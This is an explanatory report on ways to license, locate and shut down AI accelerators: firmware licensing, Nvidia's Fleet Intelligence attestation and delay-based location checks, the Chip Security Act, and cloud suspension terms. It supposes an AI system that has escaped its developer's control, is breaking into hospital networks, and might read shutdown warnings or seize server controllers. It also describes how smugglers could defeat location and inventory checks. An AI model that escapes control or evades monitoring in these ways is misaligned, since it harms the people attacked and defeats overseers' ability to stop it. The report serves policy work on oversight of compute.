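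Nvidia is not known to have switched off any accelerator in Russia or in a smuggler's data center, even though doing so would have spared it a good deal of trouble. This is only weak evidence for its denial that its chips have a kill switch, because a company that had one might not use it for fear of revealing it. Still, nobody has published evidence of a kill switch in an Nvidia accelerator, and Nvidia would risk most of its foreign business if someone found one after such a flat denial.

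The denial is about what the chips contain now. Nvidia could still write and sign firmware that adds a way to disable them, and a researcher has worked out in some detail how a chipmaker might do this.

### How a licensed chip would work

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing that Petrie could devise. A regulator issues licenses, and a chip without a valid one will not compute. The idea came from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute.

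Each license is a small file for a single chip. It contains the chip's identity number, the license's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It starts up and checks that its firmware carries the vendor's signature.
2. It looks in its memory for a license and checks the regulator's signature. It also checks that the license is for this chip, that the allowance makes sense, and that the license number is higher than any it has used before.
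3. It permanently records the license as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more work until it gets one.

A chip can store several licenses in advance, so an honest operator can avoid interruptions. The chip does not need an internet connection. The owner of an isolated data center could email the regulator a list of chip numbers and carry the licenses in on a storage device. To disable a chip, the regulator stops issuing licenses for it rather than sending it a command. Nvidia could similarly refuse to renew a virtual GPU license, but the check in this design would cover all of the chip's work.

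The chip also does not have to recognize what it is computing. Petrie therefore thinks the change would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to distinguish Ethereum mining from games.

In this design the vendor writes the firmware and may deliver the licenses, but a regulator decides who gets them. Petrie argues that chipmakers have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity. They would also lose sales. Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed gives governments a reason not to leave the decision to the seller.

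### Why existing chips might support it

The design needs three features that many chips already have. One is firmware verification, the signature check that AMD and Nvidia use. It would keep an operator from loading firmware with the license check removed.

Rollback protection makes the chip reject old firmware, even if the vendor once signed it. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept and can raise that number but never lower it. Suppose version 8 is the first to require licenses. Once an operator has installed it and the chip has raised its minimum to 8, version 7 will no longer start.

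Finally, the chip needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that an attacker cannot easily change. Otherwise an owner could erase the record of used licenses and reuse the same license forever. The chip's identity number also has to be stored securely, or an owner could give a thousand chips the same number.

Nvidia's product brief for a version of the H100 states that the chip's firmware has code authentication and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 must also have secure memory to store the minimum firmware version it will accept. The inference is reasonable, but chipmakers publish little about their security features, and Petrie could not tell how much of that memory was free.

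If the chips already have these features, the vendor needs no new hardware. Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that a vendor could deploy the firmware update within a year. New hardware would take two to four years. These estimates are rough, cover only the engineering, and were made without access to the chips' internal designs. More than two years later, no vendor is known to have released such firmware.

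### A 30-day license in numbers

Suppose an accelerator performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so a license for 30 days at full speed would cover

10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would use about 38,600 of these allowances. On 10,000 accelerators at full speed, it would take almost four months, so the regulator would have three chances to refuse a renewal before the run finished.

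Petrie's design counts clock cycles instead of operations. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 30 days is about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles. The paper's example license, for 10^15 cycles, would last a little under a week.

The choice of meter affects how soon a chip stops. Chips rarely reach top speed, because they spend time waiting for data. A chip that averaged 40% of its top speed would take 75 days to use up an allowance of 2.6 × 10^21 operations. With the cycle meter, it would stop after about 30 days regardless of its workload, provided its clock rate stayed constant.

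Even 30 days is far too slow for an emergency. If a regulator stopped issuing licenses on June 10, a chip that had started a new one on June 9 could run until July 9, and longer if its owner had others in reserve. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay, but the chip's memory may not allow them. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and a chip has 100 left, the fuses would last about eight years with 30-day licenses but just over three months with one-day licenses. Restarts use up fuses too, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license.

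Petrie's alternative avoids the fuses. Each time the chip needs permission, it generates a random number and accepts only a reply that the regulator has signed for that number. Old replies don't work, so the chip doesn't have to keep a record of those it has used. Permissions could then last only a day or an hour. But frequent exchanges would be impractical for an isolated site, and a fault at the regulator's office would soon stop honest operators' work. Nvidia describes this danger, and licenses that expire quickly enough to be useful in an emergency make it worse.

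### Getting the update onto chips already sold

None of this affects a chip already in a data center until its operator installs the new firmware. Rollback protection keeps an operator from going back to the old version but not from staying on it. It also gives a wary operator more reason to refuse the update, because it cannot be undone.

Petrie suggests three ways to get operators to update. A government could order the update or make it a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases, or the vendor could make it a condition of the warranty. Operators could prove they had complied through remote attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographic report on the firmware it runs.

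These measures would work best on the companies that governments worry about least. A large American cloud provider obeys the law, wants next year's chips and cares about its warranty, while the owner of a smuggled cluster in Shenzhen has no warranty, buys from intermediaries and is somewhere the American government cannot enforce an order. Nvidia would also have to abandon the policy it stated when it introduced the mining limiter, which was to leave sold chips alone. Customers who had paid for an unrestricted accelerator might well sue.

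Chips sold before the change would matter less over time. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, they would make up half of it after one year and a quarter after two, even if none of them broke. A government that wanted to be able to disable chips remotely in 2029 would therefore do better to start with the chips that vendors sell in 2027 than to argue with the owners of old ones.

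### Other weaknesses

Petrie concedes that firmware alone cannot hold out against an owner who tampers with the hardware, but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Those difficulties would protect against a small company, but a government could afford the equipment and might need to succeed on only a few thousand chips to train a dangerous model.

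Mistakes by the vendor would be easier to exploit. If Nvidia released a firmware version with a flaw in the license check, owners could keep using it on any chip whose minimum version number still allowed it. Nvidia's mining limiter failed in a similar way when the company released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie wants independent researchers to attack the firmware before release, because a chipmaker has reasons to do the work cheaply. Petrie also recommends rewarding people who report flaws afterward.

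A thief who stole the regulator's key could write unlimited licenses. Petrie suggests dividing the signing power among several regulators, so that perhaps two out of three have to sign each license. A thief would then need two keys. But two regulators could also stop every chip by refusing to sign, so a country would want to know who the three regulators were before buying the chips.

Operators could also hoard licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could demand proof that a chip had used its old licenses before granting more.

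A regulator can also issue a valid license to the wrong company. In 2024, Megaspeed would probably have received licenses for all its chips. Petrie proposes unannounced inspections to check whether any chips are missing, after which the regulator could stop renewing those chips' licenses. It could do this without locating the chips, which is an advantage over anything Nvidia could do about the hardware it lost track of.

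### Designs with new hardware

Later proposals have mostly accepted the longer wait for new chips in return for better protection. In June 2025 Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a separate processor beside the accelerator in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It would monitor the accelerator's use and enforce rules that its owner or several governments had agreed on. Petrie's group wanted the whole system to be open source. That would partly answer China's complaint about the H20, because a foreign buyer could read the design, though the buyer would still have to confirm that the factory had followed it.

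In September 2025, a month after Nvidia's denial, Petrie published *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block separately checks for a license and stops part of the chip's work if there isn't one, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The design uses random numbers to prevent licenses from being reused, as the 2024 alternative did. The blocks need only standard circuit components, but a vendor would have to include them when designing the chip, so they could not be added to accelerators already sold.

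### What the Chip Security Act says about disabling

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office. By then the bill had a clause to ensure that the measures it required would not affect how chips function. FDD Action, a lobbying group that favors a hard line on China, listed the clause among the bill's merits in its *Action Alert* (2026) to lawmakers.

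The clause is more explicit in the amendment to the annual defense bill that Huizenga offered in June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Nothing in that text "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require a measure that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean that a chip stops working outside a permitted area. The amendment omits the 2025 bill's studies of how to modify smuggled chips and how to verify what chips are computing.

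The clause only states what the act does not direct the department to do, which is weaker than a ban. A separate clause preserves the department's other powers under export law, so an official who wanted licensed chips could argue that the department may still require them as a condition of an export license. That argument would be hard to make after Congress had named kill switches as something it was not asking for. Vendors could still build licensed chips voluntarily.

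The June text asks for reliable ways to find out whether someone has diverted a chip. Inspections, signed statements from trusted American companies, or signals that show roughly where a chip is would all qualify. It does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would give the department enough extra work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. An office that licensed a million chips every month would issue twelve million licenses a year and could never close for long, even if software did most of the work.

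The 2026 versions of the bill also allow a year for the first requirements, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger measures might not arrive until about four years after the act passes. The department no longer has to impose those measures, because the drafters changed "shall" to "may". Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, blames industry pressure for the longer deadlines. This is a guess, though the chipmakers' association did oppose the bill.

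On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the act and other chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the act to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act was not yet law on December 4, and negotiators could still change its wording. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act and two related bills, wants the United States to stop sending chips and chipmaking equipment to China. She also wants every exported chip to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which would not require a way to switch it off.

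If Congress keeps the June wording, the act will also do little about chips already in use. Its main requirement applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it to or within a foreign country, so an accelerator installed in Malaysia before the rule takes effect could stay as it is until it was transferred. Chips in the United States are exempt, so the act would not give anyone a new way to stop an AI system that got out of control in a Texas data center.

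## Nvidia's location checks on foreign cloud providers

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring accelerators. The service keeps a record of each chip and its location, which an operator can show to American export officials. Congress was still negotiating over the Chip Security Act at the time, and Jensen Huang testified to the Senate three days later.

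### From an option to a requirement

Reuters revealed the location feature on December 9, 2025, in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Nvidia had demonstrated it privately, and customers would be able to install it as an optional software update. That week Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed" monitoring service. It promoted the service as a way to save power and catch failing parts early, and did not mention smuggling.

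Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available for free in May 2026. On November 6, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in that region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Companies could still avoid registering, because they can buy Nvidia's chips without being partners. The November 30 requirement apparently removes that option. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes the tool as a condition of buying.

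Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, including whether it applies to those neoclouds already own, or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The obvious penalty is to withhold new chips, but that would not deter a neocloud that doesn't want more.

"Non-US" could refer to where a cloud provider has its headquarters or to where its accelerators are. Nebius is a Dutch company with accelerators in Missouri, and CoreWeave is an American company with accelerators in Britain. If Nvidia goes by headquarters, it will check Nebius's accelerators in Missouri but not CoreWeave's in Britain.

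### The program the operator installs

Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, describes the requirement as one to install hardware, but Fleet Intelligence is software. The operator puts a small program, called an agent, on each server as an ordinary Linux package and enrolls it with a token from Nvidia's website. The agent then sends data to Nvidia's cloud. These are the default settings in Nvidia's *Configuration* guide:

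| Data | How often | Can the operator turn it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilization, errors and health checks | Every minute | Yes |
| Inventory of the machine | Every hour | Yes |
| Remote attestation | Every 24 hours | Yes |

The operator can turn these off by editing a settings file. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the operator can also disconnect a server altogether with one command, which deletes the agent's credentials. Both options made sense for a voluntary service. A neocloud that used either one now would presumably break Nvidia's new requirement, but the software would not prevent it.

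Nvidia could notice the gap because the service records when each machine last made contact. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* states that reports also keep the times at which a machine was first enrolled and later removed. However, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which customers can change.

A chip may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as repair. If a neocloud has 10,000 accelerators, 9 percent fail each year, as Meta's figures imply, and each repair takes four weeks, about 70 will be away for repair at any time. A smuggler could claim that a few dozen smuggled chips were among them, or had failed beyond repair, unless someone asked to see the broken boards.

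### How a chip proves its identity

An operator could easily falsify an inventory if the agent simply reported whatever serial numbers it found. Remote attestation makes the chip itself supply the proof. In Fleet Intelligence it works roughly like this:

1. The agent gets a fresh random number from Nvidia's service, which prevents an operator from sending an old answer again.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings and signs the result with a secret key stored in the chip.
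3. The agent sends the signed measurements, with certificates that trace the key back to Nvidia, to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia records when it builds the firmware.
5. Fleet Intelligence stores the result as a pass or a fail.

Intel's attestation service can pass GPU evidence to Nvidia's service. Intel says the GPU's driver supplies this evidence and must run on the same server as the GPU. The operator controls the driver but cannot forge a signature without the chip's key.

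A pass is therefore good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware answered within the past day. The check would catch the dummy servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants set up for inspectors, because a dummy has no key to sign with. It would also expose altered firmware that had got around the signature check.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only for Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor older chips such as the A100 and H100, but for those Nvidia must rely on what the operator's server reports. This is a large gap because many of the chips in known smuggling cases are H100s.

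### Location from signal delay

Attestation does not show where a chip is, because a GPU in Shenzhen could receive its random number through a relay in Kuala Lumpur and send back a valid signature. Nvidia's software therefore measures how long messages take to travel between the chip's machine and Nvidia's servers, rather than using GPS, as The Decoder reported in December 2025.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so a chip that answers a server after *t* milliseconds can be at most

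*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometers away.

If a reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 km of the server. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

If Nvidia had a timing server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the nearest part of China, a reply within 1 millisecond would prove that the chip was not in China. But fiber rarely runs in a straight line, and network equipment adds delay. If an honest operator's data center were 80 km from Hanoi, with a cable route of 120 km and equipment that added 0.3 milliseconds, the reply would take 1.5 milliseconds. A reply that slow could come from up to 150 km away, so it would not prove that the data center was outside China. Nvidia would need a closer server or some other evidence.

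Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says such methods are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which takes the figure from another news report. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is too coarse to tell two neighboring data centers apart, but much finer than Nvidia needs to tell Malaysia from China. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, so a relay between them would add at least 25 milliseconds to the round trip.

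The harder problem is making sure the chip itself is answering. Signing takes time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. If the signing time varied by 30 milliseconds, that variation would hide the delay from the detour to Shenzhen. Nvidia could avoid this by timing a quick reply from the agent instead, but then a smuggler could leave a cheap server in Kuala Lumpur to answer the timing messages and fetch the signatures from China.

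Nvidia does not appear to have published how it solves this problem. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the current tool uses server telemetry and signal delay but does not explain how the tool combines them. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation mention a location and a verification result for each machine but do not describe a method either.

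Some of the location data comes from the operator. Fleet Intelligence groups machines into "compute zones", which an early guide describes as data centers, states or countries. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the agent on the operator's server has supplied the zone's name since version 1.4.2 of the service. An operator could presumably label a machine "Johor" even if the machine were elsewhere.

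This matters for audits because Nvidia can cryptographically sign an inventory report for outsiders to verify, according to its *Reports* page. Nvidia states that a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not prove that every entry is true, so an official reading the report would need to know which locations Nvidia had measured and which the operator had typed in.

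### What Nvidia can see and change

The agent shows Nvidia in detail how hard each machine is working. It monitors the GPU's power, clock speed, utilization and memory, as well as network traffic, drivers and containers, according to Nvidia (2026). In its launch post, Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition. None of the documented data would reveal a tenant's prompts, files or models.

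Nvidia could still guess what kind of work the GPUs are doing. Thousands of GPUs that run near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model. GPUs that get busier every morning and quieter every night are more likely to be serving a chatbot. Neither pattern would show what the model is for.

The data would not normally show who the tenant was, either. Nvidia offers the service to cloud tenants as well as operators, and the release notes describe separate alert settings for a cloud provider and its tenants. If a tenant used the service, Nvidia could probably connect that tenant to particular machines. But a tenant with something to hide would be unlikely to sign up, so Nvidia would have to ask the neocloud who the tenant was.

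Nvidia describes the agent as "read-only" and says it cannot change how a GPU is set up or operates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in 2025 that Nvidia would not be able to switch off a smuggled GPU even if the software located it. Operators can check that the agent is read-only because Nvidia publishes its source code. They run the agent with administrator rights, so Nvidia could write a later version that did more, but operators could read that version's code too before installing it.

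### Revoking a chip's certificate

Nvidia could probably revoke a chip's certificate. It issues the certificates that authenticate each chip's key, and its attestation software can use Nvidia's online service to check whether a certificate is still valid. The launch post for Fleet Intelligence does not discuss revocation, and Nvidia is not known to have revoked a certificate because a chip was smuggled.

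After revocation, the chip would fail every later attestation check. The failure would show up in the operator's inventory and in any report the operator gave to an auditor. The operator could also lose tenants who use confidential computing, in which the chip protects a tenant's data from the server's owner. These tenants want proof that the chip is genuine before they send it anything secret, and many use software that rejects a chip without that proof.

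Revoking a chip's certificate would not interrupt ordinary work or slow a training run, because the driver does not check for a valid certificate before it runs a CUDA program. Even in confidential computing, the tenant's own software normally decides whether to accept the chip, so a tenant could knowingly accept a smuggled one. Revocation would hurt a neocloud that sells to banks and hospitals much more than a company that trains models on its own smuggled cluster.

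Revocation would be much more powerful if it made the operator lose something it needed. For example, Nvidia could refuse to repair any chip that failed attestation. Under Petrie's design for licensed chips, a regulator could refuse to renew the license. Fleet Intelligence includes neither measure.

### How many chips the service covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company has not published the total number in use, so nobody can reliably calculate what share that is.

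The service probably covers a small share of Nvidia's accelerators. Megaspeed alone has bought more than 136,000 GPUs since 2023. As a rough estimate, if half of the $89.0 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to July 2026 came from accelerators priced like Megaspeed's GB300s, at $45,000 each, Nvidia would have sold about a million that quarter, ten times as many as the service covers.

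The new requirement should raise the number, but it applies only to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. A university, telephone company or AI developer with its own data center abroad would apparently not have to join, so a smuggler could set up a company that isn't a neocloud.

### Inspections after delivery

Nvidia also checks in person that products are where they are allowed to be. It said on November 30 that it would continue these "post-shipment verifications at customer sites", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Checks of this kind failed to establish where Megaspeed's chips were.

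Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. Suppose a neocloud has secretly sold 5 percent of its 1,250 servers. If inspectors choose 60 from its inventory at random and ask to see them, the chance that all 60 are there is about 0.95 to the power of 60, or less than 5 percent. The inspectors would therefore very likely find that servers are missing, provided they chose the sample themselves and nobody had time to bring any servers back.

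Attestation would make such a visit more useful. An inspector could have each chosen server sign a fresh random number on the spot, which a dummy server could not do. The electronic inventory would also give the inspector a list to choose from, although an early version of Fleet Intelligence sometimes showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Between visits, Nvidia would again have to rely on the software.

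### The rule on remote access

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule on the remote use of chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, in November 2026 because Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The bureau said it wanted to ensure that nobody could get around its restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

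TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* explains that the rule requires a license to ship advanced accelerators to any data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies from countries that cannot buy the chips themselves. It takes fewer newer chips than H100s to reach the threshold of 12 million points. A B200 has about 36,000 points, so about 334 of them, or 42 eight-chip servers, would reach it. Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days from November 19, when the rule took effect, to comply.

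The rule is stricter for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. According to Martin, companies need a license to export advanced chips to any of them. This would explain why Nvidia reportedly asked its server makers to stop deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries that month.

Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide and asked Congress to give BIS clear authority for it. That request suggests some doubt about whether existing export law covers the rental of a computer that stays where it is. Congress wrote that law mainly for goods and technology that cross borders.

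TechPowerUp writes that Fleet Intelligence will help apply the rule, but the software checks where chips are, not who rents them. If a neocloud in Johor rents 5,000 B200s to a company in Beijing, every chip is where it should be and passes every check, even though the neocloud has gone far over the limit. To detect this, Nvidia would need the customer lists that it now reportedly demands before it allocates chips, and some way to check that they were complete.

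### Objections from operators and from China

Companies that sell Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia complain mostly about delay. Richard Rudometkin is vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that opened a regional office in Malaysia after building up customers there. He told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he had no objection to Fleet Intelligence itself, and said his company would promise to use it if that helped customers get approval.

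Another concern for neoclouds is that the service would show Nvidia minute by minute how busy their machines are. Nvidia decides how many chips they get, guarantees some of their loans and rents capacity from them. A neocloud whose GPUs sat idle half the time would not want Nvidia to know that before the two negotiated a price. Nvidia has not explained which of its employees may see the data, or whether it will give BIS anything beyond what an audit requires. The answers matter to tenants too, and *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) discusses what they should clarify.

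China's main objection, which is to tracking, predates the requirement. Its internet regulator complained about both tracking and remote shutdown when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. Nvidia can still truthfully answer that its chips contain no tracking hardware and that the agent's code is public, but it can no longer say that every customer is free to decline the software.

It is also unclear from the announcement whether a neocloud inside China counts as a "non-US" one. If it does, a Chinese company that legally bought accelerators from Nvidia would have to regularly send data from its servers to an American company, which the regulator that summoned Nvidia would be unlikely to allow. If Nvidia exempts China, it will not check the location of the chips it sells in the country where it most needs to know who has them.

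## An emergency request to stop one customer

In a hypothetical case, a neocloud in Norway owns 10,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators and rents all of them to one AI developer. American officials conclude that an AI system running on those chips is breaking into hospital networks and that the developer has lost control of it. They ask Nvidia to stop the system. Nvidia sold the chips legally, and the neocloud has broken no rules.

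Nvidia would have a much easier job if the developer were using one of Nvidia's own services.

### Services that Nvidia and AMD offer themselves

Under the September 2025 agreement that covers DGX Cloud, Nvidia may suspend a customer, or a single user in a customer's account, at any time for any reason that could justify ending the contract. Those reasons include a material breach and Nvidia's reasonable judgment that it must act to comply with the law. The agreement forbids customers from violating the security of any network, so if a customer's AI system were breaking into hospital networks, Nvidia could suspend that customer without waiting for a government order.

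A customer has thirty days to fix a breach before Nvidia may terminate the contract, but the suspension clause has no waiting period. Nvidia "will strive" to give notice beforehand but may give it afterward. The suspended customer must stop using the service and gets no refund. Nvidia can suspend free and pre-release services for any reason.

Nvidia can also see more of what happens on these services than on chips it has sold, though how much more depends on the contract. Under its DGX Cloud terms (Nvidia, 2025), the company monitors the jobs, uploaded data and logs of companies trying out the service. It collects performance and usage data from paying customers, but promises to use their content only to provide the service.

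Developers can also try AI models that Nvidia hosts on its website. Nvidia's general terms for its sites let it withdraw anything without notice, and block or scan what users send, including when law enforcement asks. Some hosted models have their own terms. For example, the page for *usdcode*, a model that writes code for 3D scenes, refers users to separate trial terms.

AMD needs even less justification to suspend a user. The terms of its Developer Cloud let AMD cut off access "immediately and without notice" for a violation or a "potential violation". AMD's *Instinct GPU Evaluation Program* has the same clause. However, AMD provides both services on other companies' clouds. According to AMD, a developer who pays for the Developer Cloud opens an account with one of those companies and gives it the payment details. AMD could remove the developer from its program, but it might need the other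 company to stop the machines.

An emergency on this scale is unlikely to start on any of these services. AMD's service is for individual developers and open-source contributors, and Nvidia reportedly uses most of DGX Cloud for its own research.

### What the neocloud's contract allows

Some neoclouds give themselves similar powers. Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* lets it suspend a customer immediately and without notice for attacking any network, including one outside Nebius. It may also copy the memory of the customer's virtual machines to investigate. Under its standard agreement, Nebius (2026) may suspend a customer if it has to do so to comply with a government agency's request. It may also suspend a customer for a reasonable time while it investigates a reasonable doubt about whether the customer has broken the rules. This last power is the most useful in an emergency, because nobody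 is likely to have proof in the first hour.

CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) likewise lets CoreWeave decide in good faith, without proof, that a customer has violated it. CoreWeave may also block the customer's traffic, but the policy does not oblige it to act.

A large AI developer can negotiate much stronger protection. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI forbids CoreWeave to suspend the service except when a law enforcement order expressly requires it, when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand, during agreed outages, or because of events outside CoreWeave's control. These exceptions do not include a request from Nvidia or an informal request from a government.

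CoreWeave must also notify OpenAI immediately, unless the law prevents it, and help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order if OpenAI wants to. These protections are reasonable for a company whose products depend on rented machines. But if the Norwegian neocloud had a similar contract, it would have to warn the developer, and an AI system that could read the developer's email might see the warning too.

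### Why Nvidia cannot stop the chips itself

Nvidia has no account to suspend, because the developer rents the machines from the neocloud. A tenant may have to go through the neocloud even for help with an Nvidia program. Nebius, for example, provides the customer support for one Nvidia application it offers and may pass problems on to Nvidia.

Nvidia would also struggle to check the officials' claim. Fleet Intelligence might show that 10,000 GPUs in Norway were busy, but not that they were being used to attack hospitals. Nvidia's license for its AI software requires customers to report any misuse they know of or suspect, so Nvidia would depend on the developer or the neocloud to report the attacks.

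Finally, Nvidia cannot send the chips a command to stop, because the Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only. Even if the developer were using virtual GPUs with licenses from Nvidia's cloud service, refusing to renew those licenses would normally take most of a week to have any effect.

### The first day

Suppose the officials call Nvidia at 14:00 in Norway, which is 08:00 in Washington and 05:00 at Nvidia's headquarters in California.

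**14:00.** Whoever answers has to check that the call is genuine. In 2021, hackers posing as police used forged emergency requests to obtain customer data from Apple and Meta, and a rival or a hostile government might use the same trick to shut down a competitor's data center. Nvidia would have to call the agency back on a number it already had.

The officials may not need Nvidia to find the machines. The hospitals' logs probably contain the internet addresses the attacks came from, and public registries list the company responsible for each block of addresses, usually with a contact for reporting abuse. An official could look up the neocloud in a few minutes and call it directly.

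**15:00.** Nvidia reaches the neocloud's operations staff and asks them to suspend the developer. Nvidia may be more helpful than the officials, because the staff already know people at Nvidia and are more likely to believe them than a stranger from a foreign government.

If the neocloud agrees, it can act within minutes. Ideally, it would first disconnect the servers from the internet, which would stop the attacks from those machines and preserve the contents of their memory for investigators. A technician could then switch off all 1,250 servers, which hold eight GPUs each, by running a script that tells every management controller to cut the power. If the AI system had taken over those controllers, staff could cut the power to the racks by hand.

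If the developer stopped paying, the shutdown would cost the neocloud about $72,000 an hour in lost rent, or $1.7 million a day, at $7.19 an hour per GPU. That is a modest price for stopping attacks on hospitals. The shutdown would not recover any copies of the AI system that had already spread to other computers.

**17:00.** Suppose instead that the neocloud refuses, because its contract resembles the one between CoreWeave and OpenAI and it fears a lawsuit. Nvidia could threaten to delay the neocloud's next chips. A long delay could cost the neocloud far more than a few days' rent, so if it wanted more chips, it would take the threat seriously.

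But the neocloud might lose even more if its only tenant left and sued it. Nvidia could probably persuade it faster by promising to cover its losses. Nvidia already guarantees some neoclouds' loans, so such a promise would not be unusual, though its lawyers might need more than an hour to draft it.

**20:00.** It is 11:00 in California, and Nvidia's senior lawyers are at work. They could end the neocloud's license to use Nvidia's drivers, cancel its support or remove it from the partner program. None of these steps would stop the AI system that night, and they might make the neocloud less willing to talk.

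If the neocloud still refuses the next morning, the officials will need help from the Norwegian government, which can send police to the building. It could also have the site's internet and electricity cut off. The chips and their cooling would need roughly 20 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. But data centers usually have generators that can keep them running for hours or days, so the police would have to turn those off too.

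Nvidia could do even less if the developer owned the data center, because there would be no separate operator to persuade. It could still offer engineers who know how to shut the machines down safely, but they could help only if someone let them in.

### What happened when the government ordered Anthropic to act

An American order can take effect quickly when a company runs its own service. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

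Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. It complied even though it thought the problem was minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The models ran on machines Anthropic controlled, so no customer could keep them running.

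The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping that review saves time in a real emergency but removes a chance to catch a mistake.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. American users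 unconnected to the original concern had lost access for more than two weeks.

### Whether the government could make Nvidia withhold updates

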